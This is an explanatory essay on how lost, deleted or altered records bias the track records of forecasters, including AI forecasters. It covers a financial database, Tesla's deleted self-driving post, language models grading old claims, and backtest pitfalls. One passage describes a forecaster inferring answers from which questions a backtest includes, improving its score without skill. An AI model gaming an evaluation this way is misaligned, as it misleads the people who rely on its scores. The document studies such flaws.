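Archived copies of a site's pages may exist even if the site is on a list of those that block the Internet Archive's crawler. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the Guardian still lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, so there may be copies that ordinary readers can't easily see. Other sites use a file called robots.txt to request that the crawler stay away, but the file can't enforce the request. The Intercept (2023) recounts that the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop following these requests.

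A publisher's restriction applies to all its articles, whether their forecasts turn out right or wrong, so it shouldn't bias the hit rate within one newspaper. But restrictions make some newspapers' forecasts harder to check than others'. They can also leave the publisher with the only full copy of an old article, so outsiders can't tell whether its wording has changed.

### When lost pages bias the hit rate

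Suppose a forecaster published 100 forecasts on separate pages and 20 came true. If 38% of the pages vanish regardless of what they contain, about 12 hits and 50 misses remain, and the hit rate is still about 20%.

But other websites may have copied some of the forecasts. If they copied every hit and no misses, all 20 hits survive alongside the 50 misses, and the hit rate rises to 29%. If they copied every miss and no hits, it falls to 13%. With the higher Ahrefs figure, under which 66% of pages disappear, the hit rate is 42% in the first case and 8% in the second.

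So decay can cause a large error, but only when losses are heavy and copying is very selective. It could not make this forecaster appear to be right 67% of the time, the figure from the earlier example in which hits were eight times as likely to survive as misses. For that, misses would have to vanish much more often than ordinary pages do, perhaps because their author removes them or nobody looks for them.

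The timing of the copies also matters. Newspaper editors who reprint a forecast on the day it appears don't know whether it will come true. They may favour bold forecasts or famous forecasters, but they can't directly favour forecasts that come true. People who quote an old forecast after the event can choose it because it came true or, if they are critics looking only for failures, because it didn't.

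### Seven downloads of one database

The best measurements of a changing forecast record come from finance. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) examined I/B/E/S, a commercial database of stock analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares in American companies. The records begin in 1993, and researchers use them to study which analysts pick stocks well. Entries for a past year, such as 1998, should not change. Ljungqvist and colleagues had seven copies of the database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007, and compared each with the next for the period both covered.

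| Downloads compared | Records in the earlier one | Deleted | Added | Rating altered | All changes, including removed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 2,241 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 493 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 8,973 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 3,965 | 33,335 | 2,411 | 17.4% |
| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 1,589 | 21.7% |
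| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 121 | 1.6% |

The last column also includes recommendations that lost the analyst's name, nearly 24,000 across all the comparisons. These stay in the database but drop out of the analyst's track record.

Thomson Financial, which sold the database, attributed most of the deletions and additions to a clerical error. Brokerage firms use their own terms for ratings, and a translation table converted these to a five-point scale. When a firm changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk sometimes typed the new term over the old one. The software could then no longer translate the firm's earlier "market perform" ratings, so they were all missing from the next copy of the database. In September 2001, one firm lost 1,716 recommendations this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers.

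Thomson altered the ratings because some firms that had switched to a simpler scale asked it to convert their old recommendations to match. The firms may have wanted only a consistent series, but the database then contained ratings that investors had never seen at the time. Thomson also permanently deleted some records at the request of firms that no longer wanted them in the database, and it told clients about these deletions.

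The largest figure, 21.7%, probably overstates how many genuine records disappeared. Thomson had mistakenly included recommendations from eight research groups that used algorithms, and it removed them between the 2004 and 2005 downloads. Those removals probably account for many of the 92,244 deletions.

These errors did not affect all analysts equally, although clerical errors might be expected to. Ljungqvist and colleagues called a recommendation bold if it was at least one point on the scale from the recent average for that company. In every comparison, bold recommendations made up a larger share of the changed records than of the whole database. The translation error may be part of the reason, because it could remove all of a firm's "sell" ratings at once. Analysts seldom advise selling, so those ratings would often have been far from the average.

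The changes also distorted measures of analysts' skill. The researchers ranked analysts every six months by how share prices moved around their upgrades and downgrades, then checked whether the top fifth continued to outperform the bottom fifth over the next six months. For comparison they used the 2007 download, in which Thomson had corrected its errors. They first restored the ratings that firms had asked Thomson to convert. The top fifth did continue to outperform in this corrected data, but the gap was 15% larger in the 2001 download, 20.5% larger in the 2002 one and 7.5% larger in the 2004 one. The other three downloads showed no statistically significant difference from the corrected data.

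Other errors made analysts look worse. Shares rose by an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade in the corrected data, but by only 2.30% in the 2004 download. The download also understated reactions to downgrades. These errors would be surprising if analysts or their employers had been tampering with the database to impress investors. An accidental error can bias a record in either direction, and the people who keep the record may not know which.

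Accounting researchers later repeated the comparison with 2008 and 2015 copies of the recommendations and found far fewer changes. Only 0.25% of the records had disappeared and 0.07% had a different rating, although additions came to 4.38%. Thomson's corrections therefore seem to have lasted.

The same researchers found much larger changes in a companion file of analysts' forecasts of company profits, which are closer to AI forecasts than recommendations are. Of nearly two million annual forecasts in a 2009 copy, about 12% were missing from a 2015 copy, which also contained about 118,000 that the older one lacked. Firms that had left the database accounted for only about 7% of the missing forecasts. The forecasts in the newer copy were more accurate, but the typical error across the whole file differed by less than 1%. Comparisons between analysts changed much more, with the estimated effects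 of an analyst's experience and firm size on accuracy shifting by over 30%.

Collections of AI forecasts are far smaller, and people edit them by hand, so they are unlikely to suffer from this error, but they do change. AI Impacts, for example, reduced the MIRI dataset from 95 predictions to 65 and published its reasons, so readers can judge whether they agree. An unexplained change would be harder to spot, and a few wrong deletions from a list of 65 forecasts could matter more than thousands from a database of 400,000.

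### Tesla's post about self-driving hardware

In a well-documented case involving AI, Tesla deleted a blog post it had published on 19 October 2016, titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". Tesla wrote that the cars had the equipment to drive themselves much more safely than a person could. Nobody could test this until the software existed, so it was in effect a forecast, with no deadline, that the cars would need no better hardware.

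Tesla's blog post about self-driving hardware disappeared in August 2024. Electrek's *Tesla deletes its blog post stating all cars have self-driving hardware* reported that Tesla had removed all its blog posts from before 2019. Rogelberg (2024), in *Tesla scrubs Elon Musk’s original brainchild manifesto from its website*, confirmed the removal and noted the post's caveats that the self-driving features would work only after extensive software testing and government approval.

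Tesla's motive is unclear, and it did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. It was facing a class action that accused it of misleading customers about self-driving, so it may have wanted to hide one embarrassing claim. But it had also removed Musk's 2006 plan for the company, which it had praised to investors a few months earlier, and a harmless article about the efficiency of its first car. A general clear-out would explain the removals equally well. Either way, visitors to the website could no longer see what Tesla had told its customers.

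They could still find the post elsewhere. The Wayback Machine has a copy, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprinted the announcement on the day it appeared. CleanTechnica can't have chosen the forecast because it failed, since nobody yet knew that it would. It copied the announcement because Tesla was famous and the claim was exciting. A similar claim by an obscure start-up might have had no copies.

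Tesla also changed its wording over time. In March 2024 it added "(Supervised)" to the name of its "Full Self-Driving" software. Electrek's *Tesla changes ‘all cars have self-driving hardware’ wording as HW3 lawsuits loom* (2025) describes a later shareholder letter that called every new Tesla "designed for autonomy", a weaker claim than having all the necessary hardware. A reader who saw only the latest wording would have no failed forecast to score, though new wording for new cars is not a deletion, since the old wording can remain on record.

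More seriously, Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* (2026) reports that several owners found that their purchase agreements had changed or would no longer open. One of them, Oliver Abcarius, had bought the software in August 2019. According to Gizmodo, which drew on Electrek's reporting, the document in his account now had "(Supervised)" in its name, a term Tesla did not use for the product until 2024, and its link was dead.

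We can't tell from a new name and a dead link whether anyone changed the text of the contract. When Tesla renamed the product, its software might have relabelled old documents automatically, much as the clerks at Thomson overwrote old ratings. But Abcarius told Electrek that only the documents that would mention the self-driving purchase failed to open on his and his wife's accounts, and a name change alone would not obviously cause that. An owner who had saved the original contract could show what it said.

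In April 2026 Musk, Tesla's chief executive, openly retracted the claim. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that he acknowledged on an earnings call that millions of cars with "Hardware 3", the computer Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023, could not drive without supervision. The cars in the 2016 post had an older computer, which Tesla had already offered to replace for free for customers who bought the self-driving software. For about twenty months between the deletion and Musk's statement, Tesla's blog contained neither the original claim nor a clear admission that it was wrong.

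This forecast was so famous that Tesla's deletion did little damage to the public record. The case can't show how often AI forecasters delete their mistakes, because successful deletions go unnoticed and the news mostly covers those that failed to hide anything.

### How to score a forecaster who changes their mind

A retracted forecast stays on record, but evaluators still have to decide how to score it. Suppose a forecaster says in January 2024 that there is a 60% chance an AI will run a profitable company without human help by the end of 2027. In January 2026 they publicly lower this to 20%, and the event does not happen.

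| What the evaluator scores | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The first forecast only | 0.36 |
| The last forecast only | 0.04 |
| The average over all four years | 0.20 |
| Nothing, because the forecaster deleted it and nobody has a copy | None |

If evaluators score only the first forecast, the forecaster gains nothing by admitting the error two years early. If they score only the last one, anybody can get a nearly perfect score by waiting until the day before the deadline. Averaging the score over time avoids both problems. The forecaster does better than the 0.36 they would have scored by staying at 60% throughout, but the two years of overconfidence still count. Revising also carries a risk, because lowering the forecast would have worsened the average from 0.16 to 0.40 if the event had happened.

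Forecasts that give only a date need a different rule. If someone predicts an event by 2025 and later moves the date to 2028, the first forecast should count as a miss when 2025 ends without the event, and the second should count as a new forecast. Otherwise a forecaster could avoid ever being wrong by moving the date. According to Electrek, Musk has promised every year since 2018 that self-driving without supervision would arrive by the end of that year. A record that kept only his latest date would contain one open forecast and no misses, while a full record would contain a miss for every year that has ended. As with repeated successes, though, misses that follow from one belief count for less than unrelated ones.

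It also matters whether a revision comes before or after the deadline. If a forecaster who predicted something for 2025 says in 2024 that the date now looks too early, others can still use that information. Saying so in 2026 only admits what everyone can already see. A late admission saves others from arguing about the outcome, but it shouldn't improve the forecaster's score.

Retracted forecasts should also stay in any list that would have included them. Armstrong followed this rule with his own 2007 prediction. If evaluators removed forecasts whenever their authors disowned them, retracting a forecast would have the same effect on the hit rate as deleting it.

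Readers often treat a changed forecast as an embarrassment, and critics may quote the original and the correction as two separate failures, which can make deletion more attractive. Suppose a forecaster loses one unit of reputation by revising a forecast in public and three by getting caught deleting it. A purely selfish forecaster would then do better to delete it if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. If readers were more forgiving and the forecaster lost only half a unit by revising, the chance would have to be below one in six.

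Forecasters who delete a claim are more likely to be caught if other people have copies. Tesla is so famous that someone would almost certainly notice if it deleted a well-known claim, so deletion would do little to hide it. A researcher with a few hundred readers may have almost no chance of being caught, and even less when websites block the Internet Archive. Judging revisions harshly is therefore most likely to encourage deletion among the forecasters whose records are already the hardest to check.

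## Rebuilding and preventing gaps in the record

People who try to remember old AI forecasts mostly recall the famous ones. A fairer method is to choose a website and a period, then read everything people posted there. Forecasts then enter the sample because of where and when they appeared, whether or not they came true. This used to take too long for large archives, but language models can now do the reading quickly.

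### Grading Hacker News ten years later

*Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes one attempt. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy downloaded the 30 front-page articles, along with their comments, for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He sent the 930 threads to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking, which could use a web browser, according to the project's website, *HN Time Capsule* (2025). The model graded users from A+ to F, and Karpathy's program averaged the grades into a ranking. The run took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a thread.

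Readers had voted these articles onto the front page in 2015, so the choice of threads did not depend on later events. The month includes the announcement of OpenAI, but also many topics that nobody would now think to look up. The sample includes wrong comments by unknown users, which almost never appear in lists of famous failures. It could be collected only because Hacker News still shows its old discussions at their original addresses.

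Selection bias returned when the model chose whom to grade. Karpathy asked it for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments and for grades for "specific people", without naming them. The model had information about events since 2015, so it could pick out comments that those events had made interesting. If it were three times as likely to pick a correct prediction as a wrong one, a true hit rate of 20% would look like 43%.

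Many of the graded comments were not predictions. Users gave examples in a Hacker News discussion of the project. One user got an A for saying they had never seen a certain video game corrupt a saved file. Another got a C- for supposedly predicting that the programming language Swift would rival JavaScript, but the full comment reads more like a hope. A third got an F for doubting that every website needed encryption, even though the comment ended with an update admitting that other people had raised good points.

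Some grades were better. In 2015, one user wrote that the smartwatch maker Pebble would probably not be more successful in the long term than Oculus, which made virtual-reality headsets. Pebble shut down about a year later, and the model rated the user's comment the most prescient in its thread.

Karpathy acknowledged in the discussion that the model too often graded comments that made no strong prediction. It also recognised well-known usernames and seemed to favour or penalise some of them. A reader suggested repeating the exercise with the names shuffled. This would show how much the names affected the grades, if someone also measured how much the grades vary between identical runs.

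A better procedure would separate finding predictions from grading them. One group would take a random sample of comments and list every testable prediction, with its exact wording and deadline, before anyone looked up the outcomes. Another group would then grade the whole list. If a language model made the list, people would need to check some of the comments it left out, because its training data includes information about the years since 2015, which could affect its selection.

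When forecasts are easy to grade, people may also change what they write and keep. One reader worried that ranking users by accuracy would push them towards safe, boring opinions. Another planned to remove a lot of material from online storage, in case someone analysed it.

### How well models find and score old claims

Karpathy did not measure the model's error rate, but *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) later measured such errors, using 50 filings that companies made before going public. Three people read each filing and marked forward-looking claims, such as plans to expand abroad. The researchers kept the 5,066 passages that at least two readers had marked, then asked ten language models to find those passages.

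Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best overall score, found 66% of these passages, but only 17% of the passages it picked out matched one that people had marked. Some of the others may have been real claims that the model had divided up differently. Gemma 4 31B found 83%, including 92% of the claims about market opportunities but only 58% of those about a company's organisation and culture. A success rate calculated from its list would therefore give too little weight to promises about how companies treat their staff.

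People also judged whether companies had kept 1,000 of the claims, using later filings.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 36.9% |
| Partially delivered | 29.6% |
| Not delivered | 3.1% |
| Reversed | 0.7% |
| Indeterminate | 29.7% |

Kannan and colleagues gave no verdict on nearly a third of the claims, because they did not count missing evidence as failure. If an evaluator counted only clear successes and clear failures, companies would seem to have delivered 91% of the time. Across all 1,000 claims, the share fully delivered is between 37% and 67%, depending on what happened in the undecided cases. These figures don't describe companies in general, because the researchers chose filings with letters from founders or chief executives, and those letters are full of ambitious language.

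The models' verdicts matched the human graders' on 18% to 44% of the claims, depending on the model. Always answering "delivered" would have matched 37%, so the best model did only slightly better. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that companies had delivered on 37.5% of the claims, almost the same share as the human graders, but it often disagreed with them about which ones. An overall share close to the human graders' is therefore weak evidence that a model has graded individual forecasts correctly. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

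Comparing several models' verdicts is one way to find doubtful ones. The fact-checking company Lenz asked five leading models to rate claims submitted by its users on a five-point scale from true to false. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the models gave different ratings to 63% of 997 claims. Some of these ratings may have differed by only one step. The figure also doesn't measure how often the models were wrong, since they may all make the same mistake.

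*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) shows what can go wrong when no person checks the verdicts. The project covered all 474 posts that Marcus, a critic of AI hype, had published on Substack since May 2022, so nobody could leave out the embarrassing ones. Claude and ChatGPT extracted 2,218 claims and scored each against the evidence as of March 2026. The result was favourable to Marcus.

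The claims that the models marked as supported included Marcus's comment on an AI-generated picture, "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". In a Hacker News discussion copied on the website frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that the main dataset did not store the evidence behind each verdict. The overall score also depends on how often Marcus repeated himself. The models marked 57% of his 120 claims about AI making things up as supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted, so he could have raised his score by writing more about AI's mistakes and less about the bubble.

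Models save time on reading and scoring, but someone still has to collect the texts. Arb Research, a consultancy, once graded old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. This took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting material, according to Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. Spicer tried to automate the rest, using one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that people had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. It missed four, including one about a space station that it may have merged with similar predictions.

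### Testing AI forecasters on the past

Researchers can use a backtest to create a track record for an AI forecaster without waiting years for outcomes. They give it only information from before some past date and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. A backtest might also suggest what a well-informed person could have expected in 2021, when few people wrote their expectations down. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the results can be misleading.

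Sometimes a question's inclusion in a backtest reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a 2025 backtest includes the question as settled, the answer must be no. This is early-resolution bias again, but here a forecaster can exploit it. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. A forecaster that worked out the answers to that 10% and said 50% to everything else would improve its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.225 without any forecasting skill.

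Researchers have also written backtest questions from news articles, which mostly describe things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly overspecific. Simple programs could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly from patterns in the questions.

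Reporters also stop writing about companies that have closed, so a question based on 2025 news would probably never mention such a company. In 2024, however, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster to predict that company's revenue in late 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Search engines can leak later information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked highly, although the institute became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page is old, the ranking may reflect what people learned later. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes a test environment that blocks articles published after the forecast date. This prevents obvious leaks, but a model can still use what it learned in training.

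A forecaster can also win a backtest by gambling. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have allowed for both results, while one that assumed a particular winner would have done very well or very badly on all those questions at once. If researchers compare many forecasters, the top one may be a lucky gambler, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

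Leaks of later information into backtests may or may not have inflated the published scores of AI forecasters. The best check is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In backtests, the system matched expert human forecasters on a widely used set of questions. It was also competitive with market prices on a modest sample of live questions, where leaks were impossible.

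Live testing needs a steady supply of new questions and reliable rulings on them. Bosse and colleagues built a system that wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and settled them the following January. An expert checked 100 of them and found that 3 should have been annulled and that the system had ruled wrongly on 4, including 2 of those 3. The researchers estimate that 3.9% of all the questions were flawed and that 4.9% of the rulings were wrong, though with such a small sample the true rate of wrong rulings could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

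The question set included many events that never happened, which revealed that the AI forecasters Bosse and colleagues tested overestimated how likely events were. On average, the models gave the events a 37% to 42% chance, but only 29% happened. A test that used only events from the news would not have revealed this.

Obscure non-events were among the hardest to confirm. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain orders. Gemini 3 Pro got it wrong because it found no reports of this and took that as evidence that it hadn't happened. If an automatic system makes this mistake often, it will record real events as never having happened. The risk is small for something as prominent as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but larger for something like a hospital quietly adopting an AI tool.

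### Estimating how many forecasts are on no list

When collectors work separately, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how much they have both missed. Suppose one collector has found 60 AI forecasts and another has found 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second collector has found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If the second collector has found 20% of all forecasts, then 40 is a fifth of the total, and there are about 200 altogether. In general,

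estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both.

Together, the two lists contain 88 different forecasts out of an estimated 200, so about 112 are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. The lists might easily have shared 9 or 15 forecasts by chance instead of 12, which would have made the estimated total 267 or 160.

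A more serious problem is that the formula assumes being on one list doesn't make a forecast more likely to be on the other. This is false when some forecasters are famous, because both collectors are likely to find their forecasts. The invented example below gives the same three numbers as before, but the true total is 325.

| | All forecasts | On first list | On second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
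| Famous | 25 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Obscure | 300 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 325 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The formula gives the right answer for the famous forecasts (20 × 10 ÷ 8 = 25) and for the obscure ones (40 × 30 ÷ 4 = 300). When we combine them, the eight famous forecasts on both lists inflate the overlap, so the estimate is 200 instead of 325. The true number on neither list is 237, more than twice the estimate of 112. Estimating the two groups separately would fix this example, but in practice fame is a matter of degree, so forecasts don't divide neatly into two groups.

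Copying causes the same error. Keenable cites the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions for Hinton's forecast, so the forecast's presence on both lists is weak evidence of how thoroughly either collector searched. The opposite error occurs if one collector looks for successes and the other for failures, because their lists will barely overlap and the estimated total will be far too high. The method also can't count forecasts that neither collector could have found, such as those in private notebooks.

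### Preventing new gaps

Some missing forecasts can't be reconstructed. Alur and colleagues point out that good human forecasts can't be collected later if nobody collects them when a set of questions is new. Several practices can help, but each has a different weakness.

| Practice | Missing forecasts it addresses | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped register | Unrecorded, altered or deleted forecasts | A few minutes per forecast | People choose what to enter |
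| Standing panel | Opinions that people have no reason to publish | Years of administration and payments | Members may leave |
| Probability for each year | Forecasts that nobody can score for decades | More answers per question | The answers are not independent |
| Rule for scoring silence | Skipped questions and unreviewed predictions | Agreeing on the rule in advance | It gives people opinions they never stated |
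| Public bet | Vague forecasts and forgotten non-events | Money locked up until the deadline | It covers only people willing to bet |

A forecaster can register a forecast but keep it private for now by publishing a hash, a short code that a program computes from the forecast's text and some random characters. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code. If the forecaster later reveals the text and the random characters, anyone can rerun the program and confirm that the wording is unchanged.

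Someone could still register both "yes" and "no" and later reveal only the right one. To prevent this, the register should show how many forecasts each person has entered. If ten of someone's forecasts are due and they reveal six, five of them correct, their true hit rate is between 50% and 90%.

Even with a complete register, graders can be generous. Giving half credit for predictions that partly came true raises the State of AI Report's score from 48% to 57%. Forecasters should therefore decide how to score partial successes before they know how many they will have.

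A standing panel repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts, including those who expect nothing dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one for AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Because the organisers keep each answer, they can see how members' opinions have changed without relying on memory, which tends to shift towards what happened. They can also check whether members who leave had been less accurate than those who stay. But a panel misses everyone who declined to join, and its organisers decide what to ask.

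Yearly probabilities make it possible to score long-range forecasts sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a development a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2029. If it hasn't happened when 2027 ends, evaluators can score the 2027 forecast. If it happens during 2027, all three answers are known to be yes, but evaluators should still wait until the end of 2028 and 2029 to score the forecasts for those years, to prevent early-resolution bias. They also shouldn't count the three scores as independent evidence, since one early breakthrough would affect them all.

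A panel also needs a rule for questions that members skip. Suppose a member answers six of ten questions with an average Brier score of 0.10, and the whole panel averages 0.15 on the other four.

| Rule for the four skipped questions | Member's score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.10 |
| Count each as a 50% forecast | 0.16 |
| Use the panel's average forecast at the time | 0.12 |

Leaving unanswered questions out of the score rewards people for avoiding hard ones. Scoring each one as a 50% forecast is harsh when the event was obviously unlikely, because a member who didn't answer gets the same score as one who thought it was a coin toss. Using the panel's forecast seems fairest, though members can still match the crowd by staying silent. None of these rules suits a commentator who never agreed to answer a list of questions. If a commentator leaves some predictions out of a yearly review,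 readers could count those as misses until the commentator reviews them too. This would remove the reward for hiding failures, but it would be unfair to a commentator who was too ill to finish the review.

Public bets give someone a reason to check a forecast even when the predicted event didn't happen. Kapor, for example, will want Kurzweil to pay if Kapor wins their bet about the Turing test. The two sides also have to agree on wording precise enough to settle the bet. But a bet at even odds shows only that one person thinks the chance is above 50% and the other thinks it is below. Long bets are also expensive. Someone who sets aside $1,000 for 20 years instead of earning 4% a year on it gives up about $1,190 in interest.

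Ordinary bets don't work for the most extreme forecasts, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone couldn't collect the winnings if they were right. The sceptic can instead pay at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if people are still alive at the deadline. But the pessimist may have spent the money by then.
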